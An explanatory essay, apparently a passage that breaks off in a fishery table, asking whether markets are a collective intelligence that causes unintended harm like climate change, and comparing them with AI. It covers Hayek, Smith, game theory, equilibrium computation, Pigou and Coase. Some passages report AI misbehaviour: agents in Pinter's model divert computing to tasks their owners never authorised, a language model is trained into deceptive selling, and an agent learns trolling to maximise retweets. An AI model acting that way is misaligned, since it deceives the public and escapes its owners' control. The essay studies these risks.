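# Markets as collective intelligence that causes unintended harm, and the comparison with AI

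## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In a market, people exchange goods, labour and money at prices they agree among themselves. Nobody directs a large market as a whole, yet bread reaches cities and microchips reach phone factories through the work of people who mostly never meet. This trade also damages things that nearly all of them value, above all a stable climate. Some writers describe markets as a kind of collective intelligence, which can solve problems that no single person could but also causes large harms that nobody chose. They see markets as an existing example of what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do.

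The argument has four premises:

1. Markets process more information than any person can.
2. Markets produce harm that is nobody's aim.
3. The causes of that harm are limited understanding and incentives against restraint, not malice.
4. AI systems that pursue objectives at scale may cause harm for the same reasons.

Premise 1 comes mainly from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices pass on knowledge no planner could gather. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio states premises 2 and 3 plainly in the blog post *When Maximizing Individual Interests Can Make Us All Lose*. One of his examples is greenhouse gases, which cost nothing, or too little, to release, while the activities that release them earn companies a profit and give their customers transport and meat. Another is antibiotics. A doctor or a cattle farmer has good reason to use them as a precaution, but when everyone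 does so, resistant bacteria spread and endanger everybody.

Economists use two concepts to explain this kind of harm. An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it and is not reflected in the price, such as the warming caused by a flight. A common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, is hard to keep people from using, and each person's use leaves less for others. Bengio calls collective resources "a form of externalities", but it helps to distinguish them. In a fishery, the fish are the resource, and the externality is the loss that one boat's catch imposes on the other boats.

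Premise 4 covers two claims that writers often conflate. One is that an AI system might resemble a market by pursuing some objective very competently and damaging whatever the objective leaves out. Researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning that its objective differs from what its designers, or the people it affects, want. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) makes this comparison and treats AI failures as a new case of an old pattern, in which people's power to act outgrows their ability to govern it and they settle on strategies that make sense locally but are destructive globally.

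The other claim is that AI used within markets may make their existing failures worse. A company can train a language model to sell, and according to *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), deceptive selling typically harms the public, so the company has much less reason to invest in safety than in sales. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) connects the two claims by arguing that developers who build AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would in effect be training it to pursue growth too.

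Markets might also restrain AI, a possibility not covered by the four premises. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026) models firms that delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions toward a goal. The agents may divert some of that capacity to a task the owners never authorised. Diversion raises the return on the remaining useful computing, which draws agents back to productive work. But it also raises the risk of a loss common to all humans, and this weakens the pull back to production, because the loss would cut the return to production more than it would cut the agents' reward from diversion. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and with their central estimates the model economy settles at a fairly low level of diversion "(for now)". Pinter presents this result as a rough guide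 to magnitudes, but it does show that premise 4 needs the word "may".

### Whether a market is intelligent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through many informal definitions and boiled them down to one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version the agent receives an observation and a reward at each step and then acts. The agent is simply a rule, π, that gives the probability of each action after any history of events. Its score is

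Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so that simple environments weigh most.

This definition doesn't require a brain, or even a single body. Legg and Hutter leave open how the rule works, and a person pressing buttons on a keyboard would qualify. So far, a market could too. Computing V, however, requires knowing what reward the agent receives, and a market receives none, because the wages, profits and goods all go to its participants. Legg and Hutter concede that something with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they add that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

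The weaker notion of an optimiser fits markets better. An optimiser is a system that pushes some quantity upward, whether or not it has desires. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system more strictly, as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points toward a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Much market behaviour looks like this. If frost kills half the coffee crop, the price rises, drinkers cut back, growers elsewhere plant more, and after some seasons supply and demand meet again near the old level.

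Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, uses the word "agent" only for an optimisation process that is "trying" to bring about its changes, which excludes a ball rolling into a valley. A market is hard to classify because the traders are trying but the market itself is not. Economists usually say that a market as a whole increases the gains from trade, which they measure by what people are willing and able to pay. That measure gives little weight to the wishes of the poor, and none to a clean river that nobody can sell. "Collective intelligence" is therefore a fair name for the market's ability to solve problems, but it goes too far if it suggests that the market has a goal of its own. An AI system that developers train by reward does have a signal of the kind Legg and Hutter require, and this is one place where the comparison between markets and AI could fail.

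### From private vices to results no one willed

The idea that people bring about large results without aiming at them is old, and early writers on it mostly described good results. The physician Bernard Mandeville, in *The Grumbling Hive* (1705), described a rich hive of dishonest bees. Lawyers stir up feuds for the fees and doctors care more for fame and wealth than for their patents' health, yet while "every Part was full of Vice", the whole was "a Paradise". Then the god Jove makes the bees honest. Locksmiths, jailers and lawyers lose their work, the price of land and houses falls, and the shrunken hive moves to a hollow tree. Mandeville reprinted the poem in 1714 in *The Fable of the Bees*, subtitled *Private Vices, Publick Benefits*. The book scandalised its readers and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Bernard Mandeville*, significantly influenced Adam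 Smith. Mandeville held that vice does good only when it is "by Justice lopt and bound", as a vine gives wine only after someone has tied and cut it.

Smith gave a milder version in 1776, in *Of Restraints Upon the Importation from Foreign Countries*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*. He described an owner of capital who invests at home for security and picks whichever industry will yield the most valuable produce. This raises the revenue of the whole society, as if an "invisible hand" led the investor to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". Smith thought that each person, in his own local situation, can judge which industry to choose far better than any statesman can, which is an early form of premise 1.

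Smith claimed that this happens "frequently", and he allowed for exceptions in the same chapter. He defended the act of navigation, a law that favoured British ships and sailors, even though he believed it was bad for commerce, because he thought defence mattered more than wealth. Merchants could not charge for the benefit of having trained sailors available in wartime.

Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), dropped the presumption that unintended results are good. He wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In one of his examples, the first man who followed a leader did not see that he was setting a pattern of permanent subordination that the rapacious would use as cover to seize his possessions.

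By 1890, when Engels wrote to Joseph Bloch (*Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*), the idea had become a general theory of history. Each person wants something, other people obstruct it, and "what emerges is something that no one willed". Engels compared the process to physical forces combining into a single resultant force, and insisted that every individual will contributes to it. The comparison fits premise 2 well but premise 1 rather badly. A sum of forces has a direction, but it has no target and does not recover its course after a disturbance, so it is not an optimiser in Flint's sense. One can accept that nobody wills the outcome of history and still doubt that the process behind it is intelligent.

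In the 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five causes of such consequences. People may not know what will follow. They may make a mistake, for instance by repeating a method that worked before in circumstances where it no longer does. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their basic values to act regardless of the consequences. Lastly, a public prediction may change the behaviour it predicts. The list supports premise 3 to the extent that it does not include malice. But it covers only *unanticipated* consequences, so it leaves out a fisherman who foresees the ruin of the fishery and goes on fishing.

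The limits of human calculation are a common source of ignorance and error. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticized the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can compute the best option. Such a person must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, which rules out "unanticipated consequences". Simon saw no evidence that people can do this when choices are complex.

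Economists now use the term bounded rationality for decision-making by people with limited information, attention and time to calculate. In Simon's model, people look at some of the options and stop at one that is good enough, like a house seller who sets $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. This can greatly reduce the calculation needed. For two chess positions, Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10^24 legal ways, and found that a simple search procedure left fewer than 100 lines to examine. Such a shortcut leaves most possibilities unexamined, and harm to strangers may well be among them.

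### Two games that are easy to confuse

People with perfect foresight can still ruin something they share, so bounded rationality cannot be the whole explanation. The AI Safety Book's chapter *Collective Action Problems* argues that intelligent agents, such as AI developers and nations, can each act rationally in their own interest and together produce outcomes that none of them wants.

A small table shows how. Two boats share a fishery, and each earns 3 if both hold back. Fishing hard raises a boat's own earnings by 1 and lowers the other boat's by 2. In each cell, Boat A's earnings come first.

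| | Boat B holds back | Boat B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Boat A fishes hard** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If boat B holds back, boat A earns 4 by fishing hard and 3 by holding back. If B fishes hard, A earns 2 by fishing hard and 1 by holding back. Either way, A does better by fishing hard. The same is true for B, so both fish hard and earn 2 each. This outcome is an equilibrium, a state in which no one can gain by changing only their own action. It is not Pareto efficient, because both would earn 3 if both held back. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could benefit one person without harming another. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest collective action problem, in which each person gains by not holding back, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone held back. With many boats instead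 of two, it becomes the tragedy of the commons.

Suppose two haulage firms are considering switching from diesel to hydrogen. A firm that keeps diesel earns 3 whatever the other does. If both switch, each earns 4, but a firm that switches alone earns nothing because the only filling station needs both as customers.

| | Firm B switches | Firm B keeps diesel |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A switches** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
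| **Firm A keeps diesel** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but are each tempted to chase a hare. It has two equilibria, one in which both firms switch and one in which both keep diesel. If both keep diesel, they are stuck in the worse equilibrium, which is a coordination failure in the strict sense. Many people also use the term loosely for the fishing case.

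The two cases differ in whether trust in the other side can make cooperation the better choice. Let p be the probability that the other side cooperates. A haulage firm's expected payoff is 4p from switching and 3 from staying with diesel, so it should switch once p exceeds three quarters. A fishing boat's expected payoff is 1 + 2p from holding back and 2 + 2p from fishing hard. Fishing hard yields 1 more at every value of p, so even certainty that the other side will hold back doesn't make holding back the better choice.

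The haulage firms may therefore need only a believable promise. The boats need something that changes the payoffs, such as a quota enforced by a fine or the expectation of meeting the same rival every season. A payoff table for a single season leaves out that expectation. Climate change mostly resembles the fishing game, because whoever cuts emissions pays the full cost and gets a small share of the benefit, though some parts of the move to cleaner technology look more like the stag hunt.

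### Unintended in what sense, and from what cause

Unintended harm is harm that is nobody's goal. It may be unforeseen, as when a mill owner burned coal in 1780 with no idea that it would warm the planet. It may be foreseen but unwanted, as when a commuter knows what exhaust does and regrets it but has no other way to get to work. Or it may be foreseen and accepted, as when a company's board reads the forecast, compares the damage with the profit and carries on. The commuter would welcome a rule that bound everybody, while the board would lobby against it, which is one way to tell them apart. None of the three cases involves malice, so premise 3 still holds, but the statement that nobody chose the harm is hardly true of the board.

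Unintended harm can have three distinct causes: ignorance, incentives (as in the fishing table), and an objective that leaves something out. People usually pursue a proxy objective, a measurable target such as profit or a test score that stands in for what they really want, and whatever the proxy omits is at risk. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) offers an example from AI, in which an agent with the goal of getting as many retweets as possible might learn that the best method is to be a toxic troll. The harm would happen because the developers specified the wrong goal, even with no bad actor or malfunction.

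Bengio's remark that market actors are "blind" to greenhouse gases could refer to any of these causes. Omission fits better than ignorance, because oil companies know what carbon dioxide does but do not count the damage when they make decisions.

Incentive and omission overlap. Suppose each boat owner counted both boats' earnings instead of only his own. Holding back would then be worth 6 and fishing hard 5 if the other owner held back, and 5 and 4 if the other fished hard, so the dilemma would disappear. In that sense, an externality is an omission from each person's objective. But an owner whose livelihood is left out can complain, bargain or go to court, whereas something that developers leave out of an AI system's objective may have no one to speak for it. A collective action problem also needs at least two parties, so a single AI system with no rivals cannot be in one. If it does harm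 "for the same reasons" as a market, the shared reason must be ignorance or omission. Many AI agents competing in a market could do harm through ignorance, omission and incentive at once.

Evidence can help show which cause is responsible, because each responds to a different remedy. If ignorance causes the harm, people should change course once they learn the facts. If incentives cause it, information alone should reduce the harm only a little, while a quota or a charge should reduce it substantially. Harm from an incomplete objective should appear even in a single system with good information, and should get worse as the system gets better at its task. Real cases will often combine these causes. A fishing company can misjudge the fish stock, fear its rivals, and keep accounts that record only profit.

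## Economic theory of how prices coordinate scattered knowledge

The idea that markets process more information than any one person can came from a dispute in the 1930s and 1940s over whether a central board could run an economy as well as markets do. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought much of the dispute came from misunderstanding the problem. If one mind knew every resource, technique and preference, finding the best use for them would be a matter of logic, but no mind knows all this. Much of the relevant knowledge is about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamer will sail half empty, known to a shipper, or which machine is standing idle, known to a manager. A central board cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

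Hayek's example was tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. The few people who know about it bid for what is available, and the price rises. A cannery that has never heard of the mine learns only that tin costs more, so it orders thinner plate or moves some products into glass jars. Glassmakers then need more materials, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for tin and to substitutes for those. Tin users don't need to know whether supply fell or demand rose, since they should economise either way. Hayek called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people would use less tin when nobody had ordered them to and perhaps only a handful knew the cause. He compared producers watching prices to engineers watching the hands of a few dials.

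Hayek claimed that each person needs to know very little to "move in the right direction", not that their adjustments would be perfect. The tin example slightly understates how much they need to know. A cannery deciding whether to rebuild its production line would want to know whether the shortage will last a month or ten years, and it can't work that out from today's price alone. Prices for future delivery help where they exist.

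### The market as a slow computer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could imitate a market by trial and error, raising the prices of goods in shortage and cutting the prices of goods in surplus. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he concluded that this method was harder than necessary because an electronic computer could solve the board's equations in under a second. On this view, the market was an old and cumbersome machine, made up of people, for solving simultaneous equations.

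Léon Walras had described the trial-and-error procedure in 1874, and economists still use his name for it, *tâtonnement*, or groping. An imaginary auctioneer calls out prices, everyone states what they would buy and sell, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until supply and demand match. Only then does anyone trade. Levin (2006), in *General Equilibrium*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the rule as

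p(t + 1) = p(t) + α · z(p(t))

where p is the price, z is excess demand (demand minus supply) and α is a small positive number that fixes how strongly the price reacts. Suppose buyers want 120 − 2p units of a good, sellers offer p units, and α is 0.2. The price starts at 20.

| Round | Price | Demand | Supply | Excess demand | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 60 | +12 |
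| 2 | 32 | 56 | 32 | 24 | +4.8 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 36.8 | 9.6 | +1.92 |
| 4 | 38.72 | 42.56 | 38.72 | 3.84 | +0.77 |

The price moves toward 40, where buyers want 40 units and sellers offer 40. Each round closes 60% of the remaining gap. Nobody involved needs to know the two formulas. A seller whose shelves keep emptying can raise the price without knowing why they empty.

The size of the reaction matters, though. With α at 0.5, the price overshoots to 50, falls to 35, rises to 42.5 and closes in on 40 from both sides. With α at two thirds, it alternates between 20 and 60 for ever. Lange knew that real markets also react with delays, swing above and below the right level, and may never settle. He also noticed that every price change on the way makes some people richer and others poorer, whereas trial prices inside a computer hurt nobody. In the market's favour, he accepted that some economies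 have too many goods, and too awkward a set of equations, for any computer to handle. He thought that neither prices nor equations based on today's demand could guide long-term investment, because a new industry creates wants that did not exist before, as television did for television sets.

Hayek's 1945 article contains the main reply to Lange. The computer in the example needs the numbers 120 and 2 as inputs, and a planner would need their equivalents for every good in the economy. Even the buyers may not know these numbers until the price moves and they find out what they are willing to give up. Hayek wrote that to suppose one mind has all the data is to "assume the problem away". Faster computers help a planner with the calculation, but they help only indirectly with gathering the data. Data gathering probably lags less far behind calculation than it did in 1967, since large retailers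 now record every sale, but those records don't show what people would do in a shortage that has never happened.

Later theorists made part of Hayek's claim precise. Leonid Hurwicz, followed by Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, studied how many numbers people must exchange to confirm that an allocation of goods is efficient. They showed that, under standard assumptions about preferences and technology, prices do this with the least communication of any method in a broad class. This strongly supports Hayek's view that prices let people coordinate using little information. But the result applies only to confirming that an allocation is efficient, and finding an efficient allocation may take much longer than checking one.

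### What an equilibrium achieves

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1951 that if prices clear every market, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could gain from a different allocation unless someone else lost. Economists call this the first welfare theorem. Its proof is short and can be illustrated with two people.

Anna starts with ten apples and Ben with ten loaves. At a price of 1 for each apple and each loaf, they trade until both have five of each. Suppose there is another division that Anna prefers and that Ben likes at least as well. Anna's new basket must cost more than 10 at the current prices, because otherwise she would have bought it. Ben's must cost at least 10, because if it cost less he could have bought it, spent the change and ended up better off. The two baskets together therefore cost more than 20. But all the apples and loaves are worth 20, so the new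 division would take more food than there is. The argument is the same for a million people and a million goods.

Levin describes the assumptions behind the theorem as "heroic". Everyone must face the same prices and treat them as given, which a monopolist does not do. There must be markets for everything people care about, including future deliveries and protection against every risk. People must also know what they are buying. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or markets are missing, even a government that knows no more than the traders could generally achieve a more efficient outcome than a competitive equilibrium. Finally, there must be no externalities. The proof assumes that Ben judges a division of goods only by his own basket, which is no longer true if smoke from Anna's oven blows through his window.

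The theorem also takes people's wants as given. *A market is a neural network*, an essay on an online forum, objects that markets supply opium and endlessly scrolling screens as readily as food and clothing, and that competition amounts to a search for whatever people find hardest to stop buying. Under the theorem, a voluntary sale to an addict counts as a gain from trade if the addict's purchases reveal what the addict wants.

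Nor does efficiency imply fairness. As Levin points out, an allocation in which one person has everything can be Pareto efficient, since any change would make that person worse off. The mathematics reveals more precisely whom an equilibrium favours. Under standard assumptions, the equilibrium is the same allocation that someone would choose in order to maximise

Σ βᵢ · uᵢ

where uᵢ is the satisfaction of person i and the weight βᵢ equals one divided by the value to that person of an extra dollar. An extra dollar matters most to the poor, so their satisfaction gets the smallest weights. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption, each person's weight is exactly proportional to wealth. Someone with $1 million to spend then counts a hundred times as much as someone with $10,000.

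This weighted sum can describe any particular equilibrium, but it would be a strange objective for an intelligent system because the weights depend on prices. If a frost in Brazil doubles the value of a Kenyan farmer's coffee, the farmer is richer and counts for more in the sum. A government can also change the weights by redistributing what people own. By the second welfare theorem, markets can support any efficient allocation if preferences are well behaved and someone first makes the right redistribution. Levin adds that the necessary redistribution may be very large.

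### The comparison with a neural network

The most developed case for calling a market intelligent is a comparison with the neural networks behind modern AI. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer measures how good the final output is and works backwards through the chain to calculate how much each earlier quantity affected it. This procedure, called backpropagation, uses the chain rule of calculus.

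*Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* applies the same rule to a supply chain. One company turns natural gas into ethylene, a second turns the ethylene into plastic, and a third moulds the plastic into food boxes. Suppose an extra kilogram of plastic yields 4 more boxes, an extra kilogram of ethylene yields 0.9 kilograms of plastic, and an extra cubic metre of gas yields 0.5 kilograms of ethylene. If a box sells for $1, competing box makers will pay up to $4 for the last kilogram of plastic. Plastic makers will therefore pay $3.60 for a kilogram of ethylene, and ethylene makers will pay $1.80 for a cubic metre of gas. Multiplying 4 by 0.9 by 0.5 gives the number of boxes an extra cubic metre of gas would produce, which is also 1.8. Each price is therefore a derivative, and each company needs to know only its own step in the chain.

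This match is exact only in equilibrium. The essay describes a market away from equilibrium as an unusual kind of gradient descent, a method that improves an output by small local steps. *A market is a neural network* gives a looser version, described there as "very handwavy", in which consumers' money flows back through firms to the suppliers of raw materials and expands whatever sells. A reader objected in the comments that the comparison leaves out what makes networks powerful. A trained network can respond well to inputs it wasn't trained on, while a market seems to need fresh feedback for each new situation. The essay's author replied that markets do adapt to new conditions and that they are always training, whereas engineers usually train a network first and use it later. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a market is more like the training process than the finished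 network.

A third essay, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, turns the likeness into a theorem. An economy that forms a chain ending in one consumer is mathematically a network with several layers. The goods are the signals that pass between the layers, and a firm that adjusts its methods to raise its profit at current prices is doing the same calculation as an engineer who trains the weights. The theorem is correct for this economy, but it relies on there being a single consumer with a single utility function. In the version with many consumers, the essay adds up their satisfaction into one measure of welfare and assumes that the market increases this measure, through a learning rule that the author says he "kinda just postulated". So the mathematics shows that prices carry the right signals if the whole economy has an objective, but not that it has one.

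### When the computation fails

In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf found a tiny economy in which the groping procedure does not work. It has one unit each of bread, cheese and wine. One person owns the bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. A second owns the cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine. A third owns the wine and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. Supply equals demand when the three prices are equal.

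In this example, bread starts at a price of 2 and the other goods at 1. A unit each of bread and cheese costs 3, so the bread owner, who has 2 to spend, buys two thirds of a unit of each. The cheese owner has 1 to spend and buys half a unit each of cheese and wine. The wine owner also has 1 to spend and buys a third of a unit each of wine and bread. Total demand for bread is exactly 1, equal to the supply, even though bread is the good with the wrong price. Demand is 7/6 for cheese and 5/6 for wine, so the rule raises the price of cheese, cuts the price of wine and leaves the price of bread unchanged.

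As Goktas, Chura and colleagues (2025) recount in *Tractable General Equilibrium*, these prices circle the equilibrium forever if they adjust continuously, and spiral away from it if they adjust in separate steps. This happens because of the effect on incomes that Lange had worried about. When the price of bread rises, the bread owner becomes richer, which raises the demand for cheese.

Levin proves, however, that continuous price adjustment always converges when all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one raises demand for all the others, as it might with tea and coffee. Scarf's example violates this condition because his consumers want goods in fixed pairs. Real economies contain both substitutes and goods that people want together, and theory alone cannot settle which kind matters more.

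The same economy also bears on whether a market has an objective. When the price of bread rises from 1 to 2, total demand for bread stays at 1, although each of the three people is consistent. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that economies of ordinary, rational consumers can exactly match almost any pattern of excess demand, as long as no price gets close to zero. The pattern must change continuously with prices, depend only on relative prices, and have a total value of zero at every set of prices. Market demand for a good may therefore rise with its price, and there may be several equilibria. Levin gives an example with two consumers and two goods in which the markets clear when the first good costs half as much as the second, the same, or twice as much.

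A single consumer with stable preferences could not produce most of these patterns. We can't in general infer what a market "prefers" from what it buys, because there may be no consistent preference to find. The theory still rules out some outcomes, so the conclusion some economists drew, that "anything goes", is too strong. Levin describes a later result, by Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin, that anyone who can observe what people own as well as the prices can sometimes prove that the people were not trading in a competitive equilibrium. These restrictions do not imply that the market has a mind with preferences of its own.

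Some rules always find the equilibrium, unlike Walras's, but these rules, which resemble Newton's method for solving equations, need more information. Simon and Saari (1978), in *Effective Price Mechanisms*, considered rules in which each price responds to how the excess demand for every good would change with every price. For a thousand goods, that takes about a million numbers, where Walras's rule uses one per good. They proved that no rule guaranteed to converge can use substantially less information. This is awkward for Hayek, whose case rests on how little anyone has to know. Knowing a few prices is enough in well-behaved economies, but in badly behaved ones someone would also have to know how the demand for each good responds to every price.

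Computer scientists have asked how long it would take to find an equilibrium if a computer had all the information. Their answer involves a class of problems called PPAD. Every problem in the class has a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in all cases, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists. In *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which buyers have fixed budgets and each further unit of a good is worth no more to them than the last. They proved that finding even a rough equilibrium, with demand for every good within 9% of supply, is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class.

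They did this by designing a market that works as a logic circuit. A high price for a good stands for 1 and a low price for 0, and a few buyers link each price to the next. For example, a buyer might first buy a fixed amount of one good and then spend whatever is left on another. When the first good is expensive, the buyer has little left to spend on the second, so its price is low and the 1 becomes a 0. With enough such links, finding prices that clear the market means solving the circuit. Checking a proposed solution is quick, which fits the earlier result that prices are an economical way to confirm an efficient allocation.

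Equilibria can also be hard to find in less contrived markets. Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis (2012), in *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets*, found the same difficulty with a family of utility functions that economists use routinely, when buyers are unwilling to replace one good with another. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (2009) traces the difficulty in markets with fixed proportions, like Scarf's, to the difficulty of finding an equilibrium in a two-player game. But Deligkas and colleagues list quick methods for markets with gross substitutes, for buyers who value each unit of a good equally, and for markets with a small, fixed number of goods.

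These proofs apply to markets as well as computers. If traders could always reach an equilibrium quickly, a computer could simulate them and get there too, unless people can do something that computers can't. Planners face the same limit, so the proofs don't justify replacing a market with a planning board. The proofs also concern the worst case. Goktas and colleagues tested a new adjustment rule on simulated economies with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods, including some types for which finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. It converged every time, and it also worked in Scarf's economy. The rule computes trial prices, then uses the excess demand at those prices to correct the original ones. Each price still depends only on the excess demand for its own good.

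The rule was slow only for buyers who value every unit equally, even though this is one of the easy cases in theory. The proof of fast convergence requires that demand not change too sharply along the path the prices take, which is hard to check in advance. It is also unclear whether a shop could use the rule, because a shop that posts a trial price has to sell at it.

### What kind of intelligence remains

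Actual markets have no auctioneer, and people routinely trade at prices that do not clear the market. Robert Axtell's article *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005; abstract in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*) treats a central auctioneer as computationally implausible and instead models people who trade in small, temporary groups. Their trading always settles down, unlike trading in Scarf's economy. But different groups pay different prices for the same thing, trading redistributes wealth, and the final outcome depends on who happened to trade with whom first. Some groups could have done better by trading only among themselves. Such a market reaches an arrangement that people can accept, but there may be very many such arrangements. Laboratory experiments with simple traders are a better guide than theory to how good the arrangement usually is.

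So the market fits Flint's notion of an optimising system in some economies but not in others. Where goods substitute for one another, prices return to the same place after a shock, as in the example that settled at 40. Where they do not, prices may circle or settle somewhere that depends on history. Legg and Hutter's definition requires a reward, which a market does not receive, and the results of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu rule out inferring a goal from the market's behaviour and scoring the market on that instead.

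Hayek's tin example still holds. A market can use knowledge that no single participant has in full, and it can find workable answers to allocation problems that no planner could write down. This makes markets intelligent in the sense that people call an ant colony intelligent, and economic theory gives little support to any stronger sense.

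## Economic theory of how individual choices add up to harm

In the earlier example, buyers want 120 − 2p units of a good and sellers offer p units, so the market settles at 40 units and a price of $40. Suppose that making each unit also does $15 of damage to outsiders by dropping soot on their washing. Neither the buyers nor the sellers pay for this damage, so the price stays at $40 and the factories still make 40 units.

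That is ten too many. The fortieth unit is worth $40 to its buyer and costs $40 to make, but the soot brings its full cost to $55. The thirtieth is the last one worth making, since its buyer values it at $45 and it costs $30 to make plus $15 in soot. The loss per unit rises steadily from zero at the thirtieth unit to $15 at the fortieth, for a total of $75. Even with the soot from all forty units, though, people are $600 better off in total than they would be if the factories closed.

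### Putting the damage into the price

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, traced such losses to a gap between what an investment yields to the investor and what it yields to everyone. Investors look only at their own return, so they put too much money into activities that hurt third parties and too little into activities that help them. One of Pigou's examples of harm was factory smoke, which dirtied clothes, damaged buildings and vegetables, and made people use more artificial light. His examples of benefits that people weren't charged for included lamps at private doors that also light the street and, most important in his view, scientific research.

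Pigou's usual remedy was to tax the harmful activities and subsidize the helpful ones. If the government charges $15 for each unit of the sooty good, the market settles at 30 units. Buyers pay $45 a unit, of which sellers keep $30.

| | No tax | Tax of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 40 | 30 |
| Buyers' gain from trade | $400 | $225 |
| Sellers' gain from trade | $800 | $450 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $450 |
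| Damage to outsiders | −$600 | −$450 |
| Total | $600 | $675 |

The tax recovers the $75, but buyers and sellers together lose $525, and the outsiders still suffer $450 of harm from soot, without compensation unless the government passes the revenue on to them. The tax does keep the feature of prices that Hayek admired, since a buyer who has never heard of the soot sees a higher price and buys less.

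The government has to estimate the damage itself because no market price reflects it, but even a rough estimate is useful. A tax of $10 would cut production to about 33 units and the loss from $75 to about $8. A tax of $30 would cut production to 20 units, and the loss would be $75 again. In this market, any tax below twice the correct one is better than none.

Pigou didn't think taxes could do everything. He wanted town councils to control building directly, because he thought isolated speculators could no more be expected to produce a well-planned town than artists who each paint one square inch could be expected to produce a good picture.

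### When the parties can bargain

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this approach starts from the wrong question. Economists asked how to restrain a factory that harms its neighbors, but restraint also harms the factory and its customers. Coase argued that the question should be which harm to allow, and that the parties would often settle it well themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

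Ronald Coase's main example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. A third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without the steer, so keeping it means giving up that $3. The rancher faces the same cost either way, so he chooses the same size of herd, and the law affects only which neighbour is richer.

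Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a simple compensation rule would not. Suppose the farmer makes $2 a year from a strip of land on which the cattle do $3 of damage. A rancher who has to pay for the damage would rather give the farmer $2.50 to leave the strip unplanted, and both would gain.

The same reasoning applies to the soot if one laundry suffers all of it. A cut from 40 units to 30 saves the laundry $150 and costs the buyers and sellers $75, so a payment of $100 would leave both sides better off. But if the damage falls equally on 1,000 households, each would save 15 cents. Somebody would have to find them all, negotiate with them, draw up a contract and check that the factories kept to it. Each household would also do best to let the others pay. Many of the people climate change will harm have not been born yet, so they cannot bargain.

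Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" and thought government regulation was especially likely to help with smoke, because smoke affects so many people. Other economists turned the costless case into the "Coase theorem", but Medema (2020) argues in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase never meant it as a theorem. He used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to expose what he saw as an equally fictional picture of government among economists who followed Pigou. Coase wanted economists to compare markets, firms and governments as they actually work, because all of them are costly and sometimes leaving the harm alone costs least.

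### A resource that anyone may use

A common-pool resource involves the same kind of externality, except that the users impose it on one another. Suppose n boats share a fishing ground, and X is their total effort, measured in days at sea. Each day earns a boat 100 − X after costs, because the more the boats fish, the fewer fish each of them finds. A boat that fishes for x days therefore makes a profit of

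x · (100 − X)

One more day earns the boat 100 − X, but it also lowers the return on every day that anyone fishes by 1, which costs this boat x. The owner stops adding days when the gain equals the cost, so x = 100 − X. The same is true of all n boats, so X = n(100 − X), which gives

X = 100n / (n + 1)

The boats' combined profit is X(100 − X), and this is highest when X is 50.

| Number of boats | Total effort | Profit per boat | Total profit |
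|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 83 | 826 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 1 | 98 |

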